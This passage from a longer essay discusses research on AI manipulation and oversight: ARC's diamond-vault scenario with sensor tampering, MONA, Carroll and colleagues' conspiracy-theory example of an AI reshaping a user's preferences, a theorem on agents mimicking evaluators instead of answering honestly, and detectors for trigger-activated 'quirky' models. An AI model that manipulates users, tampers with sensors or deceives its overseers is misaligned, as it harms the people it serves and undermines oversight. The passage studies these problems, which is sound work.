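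The two papers also distinguish foresight from hindsight differently. Liang and colleagues show their evaluators simulated outcomes, much like the forecast footage that ARC's evaluators see before the AI acts. Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its observed consequences, even simulated ones. They rank ways of producing approval by how safe they are, and they put scoring the simulated results of an AI's whole plan near the bottom, because with a perfect simulator it creates much the same incentives as ordinary training. ARC's vault works similarly and relies on an honest reporter to make this safe.

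MONA's stricter standard can rule out good actions whose value the overseer fails to see. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of their time, whose risks they considered limited. This drawback would matter more to ARC, whose AI must compete with others that follow plans nobody understands. MONA also leaves the AI with a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step, and does not protect Alice from an outside marketer.

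Neither paper tests evaluators whose values have changed. Liang and colleagues gave each participant one unchanging requirement, and their theory assigns each user a fixed set of preferences. Farquhar and colleagues measured success with checks such as separate code tests and loan records, which persuasion could not alter. A test of ARC's worry would need, for example, shoppers who arrive wanting 8K resolution and leave convinced that resolution does not matter. They might buy a cheaper television, rate it highly months later and never return it. This would count as a success under hindsight ratings whether the chatbot had taught them something true or persuaded them to give up something they needed.

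## Whether manipulation can be told from good argument

Those shoppers are also a problem for the averaging defence, which flags a conclusion as suspicious when hardly any of a person's possible later selves reach it. Teaching can produce such a conclusion as easily as manipulation can.

### The friend with a rare argument

Suppose Alice talks to an old friend this afternoon instead of the marketer. The friend might bring up many things, including a sound argument that Alice has been wrong for years about how her country treats prisoners. If Alice hears that argument, she changes her mind for good. In nearly all the other possible conversations she keeps her old view, so averaging over all the conversations treats her new view as a fluke, just as it did with paperclips.

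A commenter raised this problem with Christiano, who did not dispute it. He replied that, if everything worked, the method would remove anything in Alice's surroundings that significantly changes her values, unless she specifically wants it. This applies to arguments as well as meals. Alice can have preferences about which arguments she hears, and the AI can act on those preferences. But she may be unable to decide whether her friend is being helpful or manipulative, or even to define the difference. Christiano did not think ARC's methods would give an AI any reason to clarify the difference for her, and wrote that in that case "you're on your own".

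He compared the friend's argument to the right mixture of air, since sound thinking may depend on either without anyone realising it. But the remedy for air, a rule that favours familiar conditions, does not work well for arguments. It would protect conversations with friends, which are as old as humanity, but it would equally protect a persuader's conversation.

Christiano listed some things people could do without this kind of help. They could separate and reflect alone until they were wise enough to judge whether others were safe to talk to, perhaps by looking at their histories. They could talk only to people they trust. Or they could commit early to doing without powerful AI advisers, though he warned that the time for such commitments was fast approaching and passing. All of these options have drawbacks. People who reflect alone lose the corrections that others would have offered, and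 people who talk only to trusted friends may still hear claims that those friends picked up from a marketer.

The commenter had read the appendix as an attempt to block manipulation while letting good arguments through, and accepted the answer. ARC's filter is cruder than that and also blocks some good arguments. It averages what Alice's possible selves conclude after years of reflection, so if other people can find an argument independently, many of the selves who missed it this afternoon will meet it later. The method loses the arguments that Alice would only ever have met by luck. A view that many selves reach may still be unsound, since some bad ideas are so appealing that people keep rediscovering them.

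### Many ways to be well informed

Calling the friend's argument "good" suggests that Alice would reach a particular conclusion if she knew all the facts. Another commenter doubted this because the same facts can be presented in several ways, which lead to different judgments even in mildly interesting cases. Someone who hears whom a medicine saved before hearing whom it harmed may judge it differently than if she had heard about the harm first. ARC seemed to assume that a person who knew everything relevant would give one verdict, so that the remaining task was to get the facts to her.

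The commenter thought that averaging again, this time over ways of informing her, relied too much on people being sensible on average. Averaging is fine where people tend to settle on a few sensible answers. In other cases, they may have firm views about how they want to take in certain information, and would call the plain average biased. Sometimes they do not converge at all, and the AI should then notice that they are out of their depth and give their opinion little weight.

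ARC answered that elicitation only has to avoid unambiguously bad answers. If there is some way of revealing the facts after which a person would defensibly agree with the AI, its answer is probably not unambiguously bad. Elicitation also never involves asking how good an outcome is. The commenter replied that people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and that an AI searching for plans people will approve may be pushed towards the limits of their judgment. Another participant thought that ARC was putting the problem off for as long as possible, not denying it, because elicitation already fails in cases where the way people learn the facts makes little difference.

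That is a fair defence of narrow elicitation, where the question is whether the diamond is in the room. It is less convincing for the safeguard against manipulation, because Alice's later selves have to judge how good an outcome is, and they differ only in what they happened to encounter along the way.

### One piece of mathematics, two stories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. The usual model of an AI's decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions and one fixed function that scores what happens. They add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own scoring function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same event can then score differently under different θ, so someone has to choose which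 score counts. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI can show a user conspiracy theories. At first he never wants to see them, but once he believes them, he always does. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original state. His original self scores the first exposure -100, and his changed self scores each later one +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive after three, so an AI that maximizes it over three or more exposures will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

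Most readers will feel that the original self is right, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. In an invented example, an AI gets a reluctant user out of bed for a morning run. He hates the idea, loves running once he has started, and goes back to hating it whenever the AI stops. The scores are the same, but many people would side with the influenced self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the right standard.

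This is a more general version of the good-argument objection. ARC's average also uses only structure, namely how many possible selves reach each verdict. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, two of them their own, and find a weakness in each:

| Whose judgment counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
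| The person at the start | Can lock in her first views |
| The person she would have become without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping her do better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| The person now, with no regard for later effects | Some influence pays off at once |
| One version of her that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose |
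| Every version she could become, with each having a veto | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

An AI that follows the preferences a person starts with can still influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him in that life even after he comes to hate it.

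The last row is their own proposal. A way of acting, π, is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person expects at least as much from it as from the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_nothing) for every reachable θ

Unlike ARC's average, which works like a majority vote, this rule requires unanimity. It permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome, which could include some teaching or therapy. But the one Alice who loves paperclips could veto an attempt by the AI to keep Alice from seeing the paperclip advertisement, because the rule compares each action with the AI doing nothing, in which case the marketer reaches her. The rule might also forbid the friend's argument, because any self who never heard it could object to the result.

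Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists. They are cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one.

### Asking the AI outright

If the structure leaves out what matters, an AI that predicts well may still know it, including why the marketer chose that advertisement and how Alice would react if she found out. Alice could ask the AI directly whether she would reject a particular influence on her. This is the ambitious kind of elicitation that Christiano and colleagues doubted their methods could achieve.

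One of their borderline cases suggests why. Imagine people who think that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because people use the word to explain a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that there was no miasma. In less clear cases, the idea of miasma is too vague to determine the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues regard clarifying it as a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

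The concept of manipulation may have no clear boundary. Blackmail clearly counts and a weather forecast clearly does not, but skilled persuasion, or waiting for the right moment to raise a subject with a friend, falls somewhere in between. A direct translator converts what the AI knows into concepts that people already have, so it cannot supply a boundary they have never drawn. Asking "Would I object if I understood this?" instead raises another problem, because a person's answer may depend on how someone explains it to them.

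A still more ambitious request would be for an AI's model of human values as a whole. To predict people well, an AI presumably needs some model of what they want. Developers might extract that model and make it the goal of a second AI, since it is easier to train a system to predict than to write down human values for an AI to pursue. But "what people want" is far more complex and much less clearly defined than "whether the camera works". There may also be no complete model to extract, because people's answers about good and bad outcomes may be too inconsistent to amount to one set of values, or because an AI might predict their behaviour without working those values out.

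Friedl and colleagues proved in June 2026 that, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, feedback on behaviour alone may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect without error. A model would earn the same reward whether it learned to judge the code or to predict the engineer's labels. The two approaches would give different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show that dishonesty is likely.

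Feedback on questions about subtle manipulation would probably be imperfect, because people cannot recognise this kind of influence and would label some cases of it as harmless. If an AI can learn the pattern in their mistakes, a companion theorem shows that every fully capable agent copies the evaluator. Developers could train only on crude manipulation that people do recognise, but they would then rely on the AI to generalise honestly to the subtle kind, which the main theorem shows they cannot guarantee. Both theorems also assume that each question has an unambiguous meaning that the AI shares, which may not be true of "Was I manipulated?"

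Neither theorem covers feedback from interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest trying it.

### Checking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center had moved in this direction in 2022 with mechanistic anomaly detection, which tests whether the explanation for the diamond's appearance on camera in ordinary cases also applies in a new case. Developers need to know that bad reasons are rare in training, but not which reasons are bad.

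Suppose, for example, that the diamond appears safe in training for three reasons. In 98 per cent of cases nobody tried to steal it, in 1.5 per cent a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.5 per cent someone tampered with the camera. The developers are confident that bad reasons account for at most 1 per cent of cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99 per cent could be the complete set of good ones. A new case is suspect if one of these sets fails to explain it. A case of tampering is suspect because the other two reasons cover 99.5 per cent, but a case where a guard stops a thief is not, because the other two cover only 98.5 per cent, which is below the 99 per cent threshold.

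If thieves were rarer in training and the guard accounted for only 0.4 per cent of cases, the other reasons would cover 99.6 per cent, and a rescue by the guard would be just as suspect as tampering. ARC admits that if nobody attempted a robbery in training, the method may flag a clever new defence of the diamond as readily as it flags a hacked camera.

ARC does not compare this fault with the loss of the friend's argument, but the two are alike. Averaging singles out rare conclusions and anomaly detection singles out rare causes, and either may be good. Anomaly detection might still handle the friend's argument better. The argument is new to Alice, but she weighs it the way she has weighed thousands of others, so it would look normal in an explanation at that level. But a skilled persuader also works through ordinary trust and emotion, so manipulation might look normal too.

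ARC sketches a remedy that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a clever defence stops the thief, both sensors give the right reading because the diamond is there. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to deceive each one by a route that bypasses the diamond. The method would look for the earliest point shared by the ordinary causes of both readings, and accept anything that works through that point. ARC thought this plausible but postponed most work on it until it had a better account of explanations. Applying the remedy to Alice's opinions would require several signs that a sound change of mind produces and that a manipulator could not produce through the same part of her thinking.

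The 2025 test on "quirky" language models shows how far simple detectors were from this. Johnston and two co-authors trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others. Most of the detectors learned only from the models' internal activity on easy questions with the first group of names. They then had to pick out the faulty mode on hard questions with new names from both groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. These are averages over many detectors:

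| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On some other tasks, Llama never properly learned the faulty behaviour, so there was little to detect. It did learn the behaviour on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors did no better than guessing. The population task was also accidentally flawed, because the correct answers went from nearly all "true" on the easy questions to nearly all "false" on the hard ones. Scores were generally higher in an earlier version with only one name for each mode, probably because the detectors could rely on the name itself.

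The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer. One standard detector on Mistral scored 0.84 on questions where both modes led to the same answer and 0.81 where they led to different ones. It responded to how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer was wrong. ARC needs a detector that does this, because a good replica of the diamond looks right on camera. But such a detector would also flag a sound plan that works in an unfamiliar way.
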